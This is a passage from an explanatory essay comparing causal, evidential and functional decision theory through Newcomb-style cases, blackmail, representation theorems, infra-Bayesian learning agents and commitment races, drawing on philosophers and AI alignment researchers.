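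Brian Skyrms pointed out in 1982 that an EDT agent will even pay to avoid learning the facts. Suppose the predictor threatens to reveal what is in the opaque box unless the agent pays $100,000. If she sees the contents, she will take both boxes whatever they are. With a predictor that is 95% accurate about this too, she expects only $51,000 from looking. If she pays and takes one box without looking, she expects $850,000 after the payment, so she pays.

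### The evidentialist case

Evidentialists reply that EDT has simpler foundations. Its formula needs only conditional probabilities, which are well understood, while philosophers still disagree about what causation is, and Bertrand Russell wanted them to stop using the word "cause".

EDT also fits a general account of what it is to want something. In Richard Jeffrey's theory, every proposition has a utility, including "it will rain tomorrow" and "I will take one box". This utility is the average of the utilities of the different ways the proposition could be true, each weighted by its probability given that the proposition is true. When the proposition describes an act, this average is the act's EDT value. So according to EDT, an agent should do whatever she would most like to be true of her. A causalist has to say that a rational agent sometimes turns down the more desirable act, which sounds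 odd.

Huw Price doubts that CDT and EDT can recommend different choices. He argues that anyone who thinks the contents of the box depend evidentially on her choice must also think they depend on it causally, whatever the story stipulates. In *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence* (2011), Price defends a modest subjectivism about causation, which ties the concept of a cause to the point of view of someone deciding what to do. On that view, CDT and EDT are the objective and subjective sides of one theory. But most causalists think causes would exist whether or not anyone made decisions, so they have no reason to accept the reconciliation.

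### The tickle defence

The smoking lesion is supposed to show that EDT gives silly advice. Ahmed thinks the tickle defence answers this for any realistic version of the case, because an agent who has noticed her desire to smoke learns nothing more about the lesion by smoking. Suppose that noticing the desire raises her credence that she will get cancer to 0.8, whether or not she then smokes. With the same utilities as before, the EDT values are:

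Smoke: −9 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.2 = −7

Abstain: −10 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.2 = −8

EDT then gives the sensible answer, which is to smoke.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz examines Ahmed's argument in *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*. The argument assumes that the lesion in the smoking lesion problem works through a desire, and that the agent can tell what she desires. Bas van Fraassen questioned the first assumption by imagining a lesion that instead affects whether people who intend to smoke do so. Ahmed answers, and Schwarz agrees, that the agent is then choosing only whether to try to smoke, and that trying is no evidence of a lesion.

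Schwarz is less happy with the second assumption. Ahmed suggests that an agent who didn't know her own credences and utilities couldn't apply a decision theory. But a decision theory only requires her to choose the act that is best by her actual credences and utilities, and she could do that without knowing them. Ahmed also suggests that she would discover the desire while deliberating, when she found herself deciding to smoke. Schwarz answers that by the time she is certain she will smoke, she has finished deliberating, and that until then smoking is still bad news.

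Schwarz then constructs a lesion case that he thinks survives the defence. A gene causes both cancer and a desire to smoke so strong that everyone with the gene smokes, and would rather smoke and get cancer than do neither. The agent doesn't have the gene, but she doesn't know this because she can't tell how strong her desire is. She slightly prefers smoking to not smoking, but cares far more about avoiding cancer. If she abstains, she can be confident she doesn't have the gene, so according to EDT she should abstain. Schwarz isn't sure the story is coherent. If it is, he thinks it is a problem for EDT however rarely such cases occur.

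Other evidentialists have tried to show how deliberation breaks the link between act and evidence. In *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Huttegger defends a modest version of the tickle defence with mathematical models of an agent who deliberates in steps. Earlier writers had used such models to argue against the defence.

Ahmed accepts that EDT and CDT can disagree in practice, because some prisoner's dilemmas between similar people are realistic Newcomb problems, but neither theory's answer there is obviously wrong. In XOR blackmail, where the tickle defence doesn't help, an evidentialist has to defend paying or find some other fault with the case.

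Neither defenders of CDT nor defenders of EDT accept the premise that both theories have failed. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, makes this one of his main complaints about Yudkowsky and Soares. He knows of no case where he thinks CDT, properly spelled out, gives a bad answer, and he suspects Ahmed would say the same of EDT. Levinstein and Soares doubted that even committed causalists would turn down the random coin in Ahmed's version of Death in Damascus, but Schwarz says that most causalists don't think CDT gets that case wrong.

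### Representation theorems

Philosophers support expected utility with general arguments as well as particular cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* discusses two kinds, one about long-run results and the other based on *representation theorems*. A representation theorem starts from conditions on preferences that seem reasonable in themselves. One is that an agent who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. If an agent's preferences satisfy all the conditions, then by the theorem we can assign the agent credences and utilities so that it always prefers the option with the higher expected utility.

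The simplest theorem, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s, takes the probabilities as given. Suppose someone prefers a holiday to a dinner, and a dinner to nothing. Give the holiday a utility of 1 and nothing a utility of 0. If she is indifferent between the dinner and a 40% chance of the holiday, the dinner has a utility of 0.4. One of the theorem's conditions is that replacing a prize with something she likes equally well doesn't change how much she likes a gamble. So she must like a 50% chance of the dinner as much as a 20% chance of the holiday, since half of 40% is 20%. She must therefore prefer a 25% chance of the holiday to a 50% chance of the dinner, as the expected utilities of 0.25 and 0.2 imply. Any gamble reduces in the same way to some chance of the best prize.

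Other theorems go further and derive the credences from preferences as well. Ethan Bolker proved one that fits Jeffrey's version of EDT, and Joyce proved one for CDT in 1999.

Each condition needs its own defence. The usual defence of transitivity, which requires anyone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C, is the money pump. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. She starts with C and pays a penny to swap it for B, another to swap B for A, and another to swap A for C. She now has what she started with, less three pence. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* warns that this simple version has a serious flaw, and that repairing it requires a theory of how agents should make a sequence of choices.

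Given a representation theorem, anyone who thinks a rational agent needn't maximise expected utility has to say which of the theorem's conditions she rejects. A list of verdicts about Newcomb's problem and blackmail, by contrast, will convince only people who already share them, and many different theories could produce the same list. But representation theorems don't settle the choice between CDT and EDT, because both theories have one.

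Yudkowsky and Soares claimed that Joyce's representation theorem could easily be adapted to FDT. Schwarz doubts this, because Joyce assumes that when an agent supposes an option, its credences remain coherent and it is certain that it takes the option. The first assumption probably fails for an FDT agent, since it supposes something mathematically false. The second fails in a blackmail case. If the agent supposes that FDT recommends refusing, it will conclude that nobody would have blackmailed it, so it would have had nothing to refuse. Schwarz objects to the claim that FDT has a representation theorem, though he says he wouldn't mind much if it had none. He would also like to know which of CDT's conditions on preference FDT rejects.

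### Changing what the agent wants

Schwarz agrees that agents who refuse blackmail and cooperate with their copies can do better over a lifetime than selfish CDT agents. But he thinks someone designing an AI agent can get these benefits by keeping CDT and giving the agent different desires.

His version of the twin prisoner's dilemma has the same sentences as before, except that a prisoner who stays silent while the other confesses serves ten years instead of eight. Suppose a CDT agent minds her twin's years in prison as much as her own. Her utilities are the combined sentences:

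| | Twin confesses | Twin stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Confess | −10 | −10 |
| Stay silent | −10 | −2 |

For a CDT agent with these desires, silence is never worse and is better if her twin is silent, so she stays silent. Her twin does the same, and each serves one year.

In the blackmail case, a man has an indiscretion to hide, and if he exposes his blackmailer, they both suffer. If paying would leave him 10 units worse off and exposing her would leave him 100 units worse off, a selfish CDT agent pays once the demand arrives, and a blackmailer who can foresee this will make the demand. Schwarz suggests giving the man enough pride that he would rather bring her down than submit. If he values bringing her down at more than 90 units, refusing is the better act by CDT's own standard. A blackmailer who knows this about him will leave him alone, so he never has to expose her.

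Changing the agent's desires also avoids a problem in Retro Blackmail, where a CDT agent has no reason to rewrite itself because the researcher already has its original code. If that code includes the pride, the researcher will find it.

This approach has drawbacks that FDT doesn't have. A prisoner who cares equally about everyone will also stay silent with a selfish stranger who confesses. With the eight-year sentence from the earlier version of the dilemma, she serves eight years instead of five. A proud agent wants revenge even on blackmailers who can't predict it and so aren't deterred. Schwarz admits that his agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he says such situations practically never arise in a world like ours. MIRI's researchers expect them to be much more common among programs that can read each other's code, so the two sides disagree partly about which world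 the designer should plan for.

Schwarz also complains that Yudkowsky and Soares didn't mention similar proposals by other philosophers. David Gauthier argued in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that a disposition to choose is rational if no other disposition would lead to choices with more expected utility for the agent. Justin Fisher defended a "disposition-based decision theory". Both were responding to cases like blackmail and the twin dilemma. Philosophers had argued for years about whether such proposals work. Parfit's *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001) was his second attempt to refute Gauthier.

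### How FDT fared with the journals

Schwarz's comments come from a referee report on *Functional Decision Theory* that he wrote for a philosophy journal and later published on his blog. He recommended that the journal let Yudkowsky and Soares resubmit after major revisions. The paper had already been through one round of revision and still had serious problems, so the editors rejected it. Schwarz says the rejection wasn't because they were outsiders, and that the best philosophy journals accept fewer than 5% of submissions. He thought the paper made a significant point and could probably have been published after more work, but he found it unclear, poorly connected to earlier research, and weak in its arguments.

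One of Schwarz's complaints about unclarity concerns transparent Newcomb. Suppose the agent sees that the second box is empty. In ordinary English, she would get nothing if she took only that box, but parts of Yudkowsky and Soares's paper seem to claim that she would get a million. If they mean this, Schwarz argued, FDT is only a version of CDT with a strange view of what "would" means. Elsewhere they ask a different question, namely what would happen if FDT *recommended* taking one box. Schwarz advised them to keep that question and drop the claims about what the agent would get by taking one box.

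Schwarz also disagrees with the theory. He thinks it would be insane for someone to refuse a blackmailer one dollar when paying would save them from ruin and they will never face such a demand again. He concedes that neither side can prove its judgement from premises the other accepts.

FDT later reached a leading journal in 2020, when *The Journal of Philosophy* published "Cheating Death in Damascus", by Soares and the philosopher Ben Levinstein. This shows that the referees thought the theory worth discussing, though not that they believed it.

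Hilary Greaves, a philosopher at Oxford, made a more general complaint in a 2018 interview with 80,000 Hours. She said that nobody had written up functional, timeless and updateless decision theory with the "precision and rigor" found in discussions of CDT and EDT. She couldn't tell whether they were genuine competitors or only "intriguing ideas" that might lead to one. Greaves is a causalist and thinks most people who have studied Newcomb's problem at length are too, but her complaint doesn't depend on that. MacDermott and colleagues made a similar complaint in 2023.

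### Trouble within the standard theories

Causalists and evidentialists are still finding problems with the theories they defend. Some of the hardest recent cases for CDT come from Ahmed and concern an agent who believes that the past and the laws of nature determine everything she does, but who doesn't yet know what she will choose.

McNamara's *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism* describes a case called Betting on the Past. H is a statement about the distant past. The agent is certain that if H is true, the laws determine that she takes the first of two bets, and if H is false, that she takes the second.

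| | H is true | H is false |
|---|---|---|
| First bet | $1 | −$10 |
| Second bet | $10 | −$1 |

If she takes the first bet, H is true and she wins a dollar. If she takes the second, H is false and she loses a dollar. EDT therefore recommends the first bet. But nothing she does now can affect the distant past, so a CDT agent uses the same credence h in H for both bets:

CDT(first bet) = h − 10(1 − h) = 11h − 10

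CDT(second bet) = 10h − (1 − h) = 11h − 1

CDT recommends the second bet whatever h is, although she is sure to lose by taking it. Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* compares this to betting that you won't take the bet you are taking. Adam Elga has replied that causalists should feel some pressure to accept the second bet, because the dominance argument for it is the same as the argument for taking both boxes.

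In Ahmed's other case, Betting on the Laws, the agent is almost certain that some statement L of the deterministic laws is true, and she wins a dollar if she bets correctly on whether it is. Suppose L is true and she bets on it. To work out what would have happened if she had bet against it, a causalist usually holds the past fixed. But that past, together with L, determined that she would bet on L. With the same past, she could have bet against L only if L were false, and then she would have won. CDT therefore permits her to bet against something she is almost sure is true. The difficulty resembles the one Soares and Fallenstein raised about deterministic programs, which also have to evaluate acts that the facts rule out.

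Kment responds with a hybrid of EDT and CDT. An agent should evaluate each act on the assumption that it is compatible with all the facts her decision doesn't affect. She should use EDT if those facts determine what she will do, and CDT if they don't. When she is unsure, she should take a weighted average of the two. In Betting on the Past she is certain that those facts determine what she will do, so she takes the first bet. But Kment's theory disagrees with ordinary CDT in some versions of Newcomb's problem, and he has to give up the principle that an agent should never choose a causally dominated act.

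McNamara tries to keep CDT by changing how it handles "would". What people hold fixed when they say what would have happened depends on the context. If someone declines a bet on heads and the coin then lands heads, people naturally say that he would have won had he accepted, which holds the coin's result fixed even though it came after his choice. McNamara proposes holding fixed the answer to whatever question is salient. In Betting on the Laws, the salient question is whether L is true. If L stays true in the imagined situation, betting against it loses. He argues that the same approach deals with Betting on the Past while leaving the case for two-boxing intact. Other philosophers have proposed different decision rules or theories of counterfactuals, and causalists haven't settled on one.

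In 2007 Andy Egan argued that CDT is wrong using Murder Lesion, in which a would-be assassin may have a lesion that would spoil her aim. With the earlier numbers, shooting has a value of 2 under CDT, as it does under FDT. But deciding to shoot is evidence that she has the lesion. If it would raise her credence in the lesion to 50%, shooting is worth 0.5 × (−30) + 0.5 × 10 = −10. Egan thought she should still reason about what shooting would cause, but with the credences she would have after learning that she shoots. This apparent compromise between CDT and EDT turns out to be EDT. Egan also agreed with causalists that one should take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

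Fusco, in *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory*, shows that these views don't fit together on the usual account of counterfactuals. Write A > S for "if the agent did A, S would hold". The proof, which goes back to Gibbard and Harper, has two steps:

Cr(A > S | A) = Cr((A > S) and A) / Cr(A)

= Cr(S and A) / Cr(A) = Cr(S | A)

The first step uses the definition of conditional probability. The second holds because, when A is true, "if A, S would hold" is true exactly when S is. The result is the conditional probability in EDT's formula, so Egan's rule recommends the same acts as EDT, including taking one box. Fusco proves the same for Lewis's version of CDT, which uses counterfactuals about chances.

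CDT itself doesn't collapse, because a CDT agent doesn't condition on the act before evaluating it. But a causalist still has to explain why an agent who can foresee what she will learn by acting should ignore that information. Fusco's preferred answer is that learning a counterfactual about chances doesn't work by ordinary conditioning, just as someone who learns that it *might* rain doesn't simply condition on a new fact about the world.

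## The objection that choice cannot be studied apart

CDT, EDT and FDT can recommend different actions only after someone has specified the decision problem by giving the agent credences, utilities, a list of options and, for CDT and FDT, a graph of what depends on what. Several writers think supplying these inputs is the hard part of deciding, and that comparing decision theories on problems that are already specified hides this difficulty. Each objects to a different input, and some helped build the theories they criticise.

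A related worry appears in academic philosophy. In *Knowledge*, Brian Weatherson discusses a decision table for a man named Ragnar, who may catch a bus on a day when it might rain. Weatherson counts at least ten ways the table could be right or wrong about Ragnar's situation. For instance, the utilities might be wrong, or the probability of rain might not be 0.4. A decision theory would return an answer whether or not the table was accurate.

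### Beliefs that depend on the choice

Decision theorists usually have the agent form beliefs about its world first, then apply a decision rule to them. Scott Garrabrant, who co-wrote "Embedded Agency", argued against this order in the LessWrong post *Knowledge is Freedom* and the discussion below it.

He defines knowledge in terms of choice. An agent knows a fact if it can make its behaviour depend on that fact however it likes. Suppose an agent can push a red button or a green one. If it knows whether the sky is blue, it can carry out the policy "push red if the sky is blue, otherwise push green". If it knew which button it would push, it could carry out the policy "push green if I push red, and push red if I don't". No agent can do that, so an agent with more than one option can't know, in this sense, what it will do.

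Philosophers have also written about predicting one's own decisions. Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, complains that this work concentrates on unhappy cases such as Professor Procrastinate, who predicts that he won't write a review he has strong reason to write. She starts instead from people who predict that they will do what they have good reason to do. *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom* points out that some accounts of why deliberating agents seem free also limit which options those agents have, which matters to the dispute between CDT and EDT.

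Garrabrant's simplest example in the discussion is a world where people can do magic if and only if they believe they can. Believers and doubters are both right in this world, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer either belief. Garrabrant thinks one should believe, because believers get to do magic. An agent that settled its beliefs before consulting its goals could not reach that conclusion.

A commenter, cousin_it, replied that decision theory is for worlds where what happens to an agent depends on its decisions. If it can also depend on the agent's internal state, no theory can be optimal, because an agent could be punished just for using it. This answers the magic example, but only by excluding such worlds from the subject. Garrabrant then gave other arguments, and cousin_it found two of them strong. One is that the spurious proofs of the five-and-ten problem arise when an agent has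 a proof of what it will do before it has decided. The other is that an agent has to choose what to think about, such as which theorem to try to prove next, so its way of choosing affects what it comes to believe.

Another of Garrabrant's arguments concerns Sleeping Beauty, who wakes once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and can't remember an earlier waking. Philosophers disagree about whether her credence in heads on waking should be 1/2 or 1/3. Garrabrant would instead ask which gambles she should take. A ticket that pays $1 on heads is worth 33 cents to her if she bets every time she wakes, and 50 cents if only one bet counts. cousin_it thought this just sounded like UDT.

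Defining belief by choice has a drawback, though. Neth (2023) points out in *Non-Ideal Decision Theory* that under standard decision theory, we cannot sensibly ascribe credences to someone with any irrational preferences. Yet such people clearly have opinions. Neth's point doesn't refute Garrabrant's claim, which is mostly about justification. Garrabrant holds that the reasons for forming beliefs in one way rather than another come from what the beliefs are for.

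The programme's best reply is that it never studied choice apart from world-models. Demski and Garrabrant treat decision theory and world-models as parts of one puzzle, and they list *logical updatelessness*, the problem of combining UDT with a theory of uncertainty about mathematics, under decision theory. Since Garrabrant is on both sides of the dispute, this is closer to agreement than to a rebuttal. The reply also fits the research plan better than it fits FDT, whose formula still takes the agent's credences P and graph G as inputs.

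### Agents that have to learn the problem

Newcomb's problem specifies the predictor's accuracy and the rule for filling the box. A real system would have to discover these, and that its own way of choosing affects what it finds in the box. Ordinary reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, handles this badly.

A *value-based* learner estimates the average reward for each action and mostly takes the action with the highest estimate, occasionally trying the others. Suppose it plays Newcomb's problem repeatedly, with $1 in the transparent box and either $10 or nothing in the opaque one. The predictor can read the agent's policy but can't foresee its individual choices. If the agent one-boxes with probability p, the predictor fills the opaque box with probability p.

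Average reward for one-boxing = 10p

Average reward for two-boxing = 10p + 1

Two-boxing earns $1 more than one-boxing at every value of p, so the agent two-boxes more often. That lowers p, and the agent ends up earning about $1 a round, while an agent that always took one box would earn $10. The agent's estimates were accurate for the policy it was following when it collected them, but they contained no information about how the predictor would respond to a different policy.

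A policy is *ratifiable* if its actions still look best to an agent that is following it. Always one-boxing isn't ratifiable, because an agent that usually one-boxes but occasionally takes both boxes will find $11 when it does. In 2021 James Bell and colleagues showed that value-based learners in such environments can converge only to ratifiable policies, and may never reach the optimal one. A learner could avoid this by testing whole policies, for example by one-boxing for a thousand rounds and then two-boxing for a thousand. But there are soon too many policies to test. With two actions and only ten possible observations, there are already 1,024.

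Vanessa Kosoy's Learning-Theoretic Agenda, a research programme in AI alignment, starts from the problem of how an agent can learn about a world that may respond to its policy and is too complicated for any of its hypotheses to describe exactly. The world's complexity is a problem for ordinary Bayesian learning, whose strongest guarantees require the truth to be among the agent's initial hypotheses. If the truth is not among them, the agent can become confident of something false.

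*Infra-Bayesianism*, which Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel, lets a hypothesis be a set of probability distributions, without assigning probabilities to them. Economists call this kind of uncertainty Knightian. The agent rates each policy by how well it would do under the distribution in the set that is worst for that policy, and picks the policy with the best rating. The agent therefore needs only a partial description of its world, such as "this arm pays out between 30% and 70% of the time".

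Updating is harder with sets of probabilities. In an example like those Daniel Ellsberg made famous, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown mix. One bet pays $1 if a random ball is red or yellow, and another pays $1 if it is black or yellow. The first has a chance of at least 1/3 of winning and the second a chance of exactly 2/3, so a cautious agent, which compares worst cases, plans to take the second. It then learns that the ball isn't yellow. If it updates by discarding yellow, the worst case for the first bet is still 1/3, but for the second it is now 0, because there may be no black balls. The agent switches to the first bet, even though both bets would have paid the same on yellow.

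An infra-Bayesian agent records what each bet would have earned on yellow. If the urn holds y yellow balls, the first bet is worth (30 + y)/90 and the second is worth (60 − y + y)/90. The worst cases are still 1/3 and 2/3, so the agent sticks to its plan. Formally, each distribution has a scale factor λ and a constant b, which stores value from possibilities the agent has ruled out. A policy's value under that distribution is λ × (expected reward) + b. Outcomes the agent knows did not happen still count, as they do in UDT.

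Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a small working agent of this kind. They checked that it behaves exactly like a Bayesian agent when the set has a single member. They then gave it two slot-machine arms whose payout rates could change at every step, the first between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second between 0.4 and 0.8. It always pulled the second arm, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4, and would never switch, however well the first arm paid. The Bayesian agents in the comparison each began certain of one extreme pair of rates. As Aryal and colleagues acknowledge, a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second arm.

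In their Newcomb experiment, Aryal and colleagues used the $1 and $10 boxes and varied the predictor's accuracy. At 90% accuracy, always one-boxing earns $9 on average and always two-boxing earns $2. The two policies earn the same at 55%. The agent one-boxed above that accuracy and two-boxed below it, which is optimal. But the researchers had programmed in the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so the agent had nothing to learn. It succeeded because it compared policies instead of acts, as a UDT agent would. The experiment doesn't show that an infra-Bayesian agent could discover that it was facing a predictor.

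The last experiment does involve learning. One arm pays out 70% of the time and the other 30%, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, the better arm also has a small chance of costing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent puts no probability on the world being risky, while the Bayesian agents start with a probability of either 99% or 1%. Regret is the shortfall from what an agent with full knowledge would expect to earn. These are the results for agents that always took the action they rated highest:

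| Chance that the world is risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, correct prior | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, wrong prior | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, correct prior | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian agent with the right prior, and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. In a world that was almost certainly safe, its caution lost it as much reward as pulling the worse arm 99 times would have. Its designers also had to include the trap among its hypotheses, and the method does not protect against dangers they did not think to include.

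Demski answers the learning objection from inside the programme. In *Coherent Care* (2026) he calls a decision problem *calibrated* for an agent if the agent's beliefs in that problem match what would happen to such an agent. The smoking lesion isn't calibrated for a CDT agent, which always smokes and knows it, and so must either disbelieve the statistics or think they don't apply to it. Demski would give up calibration only for guarantees about learning, which he considers the more thorough approach. But he thinks calibrated problems are a good analogy for that approach, because even an agent that can't see its own beliefs and desires should learn over time how it behaves.

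He also concedes a drawback of UDT. A decision problem doesn't specify which prior the agent should use to judge its policies, so a UDT agent must already have one. CDT and EDT agents can use whatever they believe at the time of choice.

### Values without a single scale, and values about oneself

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object to the utility function in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They argue that rational agents needn't maximise expected utility, and that maximising it isn't enough, because expected utility theory doesn't specify which preferences are acceptable or how reasons should shape them.

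An agent without a utility function might have gaps in its preferences. Suppose an assistant is comparing two treatments for a patient, one that would give her more time to live and one that would leave her more alert. The assistant may be unable to rank them, which is different from finding them equally good. If it found them equally good, a small discount on one would make it prefer that one, but if it can't rank them, it may still have no preference after the discount.

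The usual worry is that someone could exploit such an agent. Call the treatments A and B, and let A− be treatment A at a slightly higher price. The agent is willing to swap A for B and then B for A−, which leaves it worse off than when it started. But it can protect itself by refusing any option that is worse than one it has already given up. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose building tool-like systems with "locally coherent" preferences, which no single utility function can represent.

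This criticism has little effect on the comparison of CDT, EDT and FDT. The agent in Newcomb's problem wants only money and can easily rank amounts of it, yet the theories still disagree. An agent with gaps in its preferences would also have to either condition on its act or intervene on it. The criticism is more damaging to the assumption that any sufficiently advanced AI will maximise some utility function. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say alignment researchers have traditionally made this assumption.

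Wei Dai, who invented UDT, lists several open problems in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*. The first, which applies directly to UDT, is that *indexical* values, meaning values that refer to oneself, are not stable when an agent reflects on them. He isn't sure that UDT is even on the right track. He also thinks MIRI may have been wrong to present FDT as a clear advance, and that philosophers might have been more interested to hear that decision theory is more puzzling than anyone had realised.

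A selfish agent knows that a machine will copy it tonight. Tomorrow one of the copies, chosen at random, can either take $10 or let the other copy have $100. Before the copying, the agent expects to be equally likely to become either copy, so it wants the chosen copy to give up the $10. But that copy will care only about itself, so it will take the $10. The agent therefore has a reason to make itself less selfish before the machine runs.

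UDT avoids this conflict by assumption, because its utility function ranks whole histories of the world and has no term for "me". The designer of an AI can make the same assumption and leave out selfish values. But people seem to have indexical values, and Dai doesn't know what they should do about them. He is also unsure whether UDT is right to treat the rival answers to puzzles like Sleeping Beauty as different preferences, and he asks where those preferences would come from.

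### Commitment races

In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other. If both swerve, neither gains or loses anything. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 1. If neither swerves, they crash and each loses 10. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel will beat one who watches and reacts, so both have a reason to do it first, a situation called a *commitment race*.

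An updateless agent doesn't need to throw anything away, because it chooses its policy using a prior that it never revises. But it can still crash. Suppose its prior assigns probability r to the other driver being one who reacts, and probability 1 − r to the other driver having committed to going straight.

Commit to going straight: r − 10(1 − r)

Wait and react: −(1 − r)

Committing is better when r, the probability that the other driver will react, is above 0.9. If two updateless drivers are each 95% sure that the other will react, both commit and they crash. Each has followed the best policy given its prior, and neither would swerve even if it discovered that the other had committed. An agent that reacts to such discoveries avoids the crash, but anyone who commits first can exploit it.

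Two programs that can study each other may race to commit regardless of which moves first. The one that first works out what its opponent will do has to react to it, so each has a reason to commit before thinking about the other. Dai says the problem extends into "logical time", the order in which agents work things out. An agent could try to choose its policy as if it hadn't yet worked out certain mathematical facts, including what the other program does, but Dai says it isn't clear how to make the obvious version of this idea work.

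A possible answer is for an agent to treat its choice of decision theory as a move in the game. It first offers the other driver a fair outcome, such as both swerving. If the other driver insists on going straight, the agent goes straight too, just often enough to make bullying worse than cooperating. With these payoffs, one time in ten is enough, since the bully then averages 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1, compared with 0 for cooperating. This lowers the agent's own average against a bully from −1 to −1.9, but the agent can safely study its opponent, because nothing it learns will force it to give way.

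This works only if the two agents have compatible ideas of what is fair, which is much of what they would be bargaining about. The programs that Cooper and colleagues studied have the same limitation, because they can sustain a wide range of payoffs and the theorem does not pick out one division. In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Martín Soto doubts that greater intelligence will remove the difficulty. He says he has never found a convincing argument, from Yudkowsky or anyone else, for "the easy coordination of superintelligences".

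Dai's list also includes a case in which CDT agents do better than UDT agents. A few CDT agents are mixed into a population of UDT agents, nobody can tell who is who, and everyone is paired at random for a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 3 while the cooperator gets 0. If 95% of the population are UDT agents, they cooperate and average 1.9, while the CDT agents defect and average 2.9. The UDT agents aren't making a mistake by their own standard, since they would get only 1 each if they all defected. But an agent's success depends on who else is in the population, so we can't say which theory "wins" without specifying the other agents.

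### Which realities count

Elias Schmied's 2026 series *Decision theory and metaphysics* concerns an assumption he thinks FDT's defenders rarely state. *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* uses a blackmail case like the earlier ones, in which a near-perfect predictor makes its threat only if it predicts that the victim will pay. FDT's defenders say the victim should refuse.

Everyone agrees that a victim with time to prepare should bind itself to refuse. Schmied therefore asks about an AI that receives the threat immediately after its creation. Refusing may be the better policy on average, but this AI has already received the threat and will now lose more by refusing than by paying, so it is unclear who benefits from the better average.

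Schmied sees three ways to answer. There may be other branches of reality in which the AI's refusal prevents the threat. There may be only one reality, which the AI makes impossible by refusing, so that something else happened instead. Or the AI may be an abstract computation, which settles what happens in the physical world without being located at any one point in it. He is sympathetic to such claims, and says he goes on to argue that the metaphysics FDT needs is true, but he wants FDT's defenders to admit they rely on it. His own attempt to do without that metaphysics, commitment theory, would have agents resolve now to act as they would have wanted to bind themselves to act. In *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, he says that this ultimately fails too, because nobody can avoid metaphysics.

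Dai, commenting on Schmied's post, agreed that FDT's presentation had played this down. In his own first post on UDT, he had openly suggested, as a default, a universe in which all mathematical structures exist. Anthony DiGiovanni similarly argues that people who defend one-boxing in transparent Newcomb by saying "you are an algorithm" are making a substantive claim about what an agent is.

Other commenters thought no special metaphysics was needed. Someone with ordinary views about what exists could hold that an act is good if it belongs to the most successful strategy. People use possible worlds in probability theory without having to believe they exist. A CDT agent in a deterministic world also considers acts it will never perform. Schmied replied that a CDT agent only imagines acting differently in the situation it is in, whereas an FDT agent imagines that the situation never came about.

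The commenters are right about the calculation, since the average cost of each policy is the same whatever exists. However, an AI that knows it is facing the expensive case still needs a reason to care about those averages, and telling it that refusing is the best policy only repeats the rule. It could care about what happens in situations other than its own, but then the argument depends on its values, and an AI that cared only about its own situation would have no such reason to refuse. Schmied considers this answer and rejects it because he thinks nobody cares about things they don't regard as real in some sense.

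Dai also mentions the harder case of an agent that is updateless about a digit of π. An agent that is updateless about a coin toss can suppose that the other result happened in another possible world, but this agent would have to suppose that the digit is different in an impossible world. Dai says it seems to make no sense to think that such worlds exist.

### The case for holding the rest fixed

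A defender of the usual method can accept much of this criticism. Formal fields often progress by varying one ingredient while holding the others fixed, as utility theory did. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem took probabilities as given, and in 1954 Leonard Savage derived those from preferences too. Few people would now say that the earlier theorem had obscured the main difficulty.

Studying one part of an agent in isolation has also produced results in decision theory. MacDermott and colleagues varied only how an agent treats its observations, and traced the verdict in transparent Newcomb to updatelessness. Researchers found the five-and-ten problem by studying agents that choose by proof and have no credences. In a richer model that included learning and bargaining, an agent would have had many other possible reasons for taking the $5.

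Simplifying has also produced positive results on trust between an agent and its successors. Early work used agents that had to prove their actions would succeed, and it ran into a problem posed by Löb's theorem. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) instead studied agents that maximise expected utility, under several versions of UDT, and sketched conditions under which these agents keep their properties over time.

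The method requires that somebody can eventually supply the inputs it holds fixed. EDT and CDT agents have known ways to learn what they need, but nobody can yet say how an FDT agent would discover its graph. The objection is therefore more serious for FDT than for the two theories FDT was meant to replace.

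## What is being judged: acts, policies or designs

A theory of which choices are rational and a theory of which decision-making program to build can give different advice without contradicting each other. If CDT is about choices and FDT is about programs, much of the argument between their defenders is a misunderstanding. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill suspects that something like this has happened.

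### Checkmate and rules of thumb

MacAskill distinguishes a *criterion of rightness*, a standard for which acts are right whether or not anyone uses it to decide, from a *decision procedure*, the method an agent uses to choose. He illustrates the difference with chess. A player wins by checkmating the opponent's king, but someone who thought only about that standard would play badly, so good players rely on rules of thumb, such as not bringing the queen out too early.

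Moral philosophers often draw this distinction. Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing, but someone who almost never lies and is kind to friends may do more good than someone who calculates wellbeing all day. Learning that utilitarianism is true could even make a person act worse by utilitarian standards.

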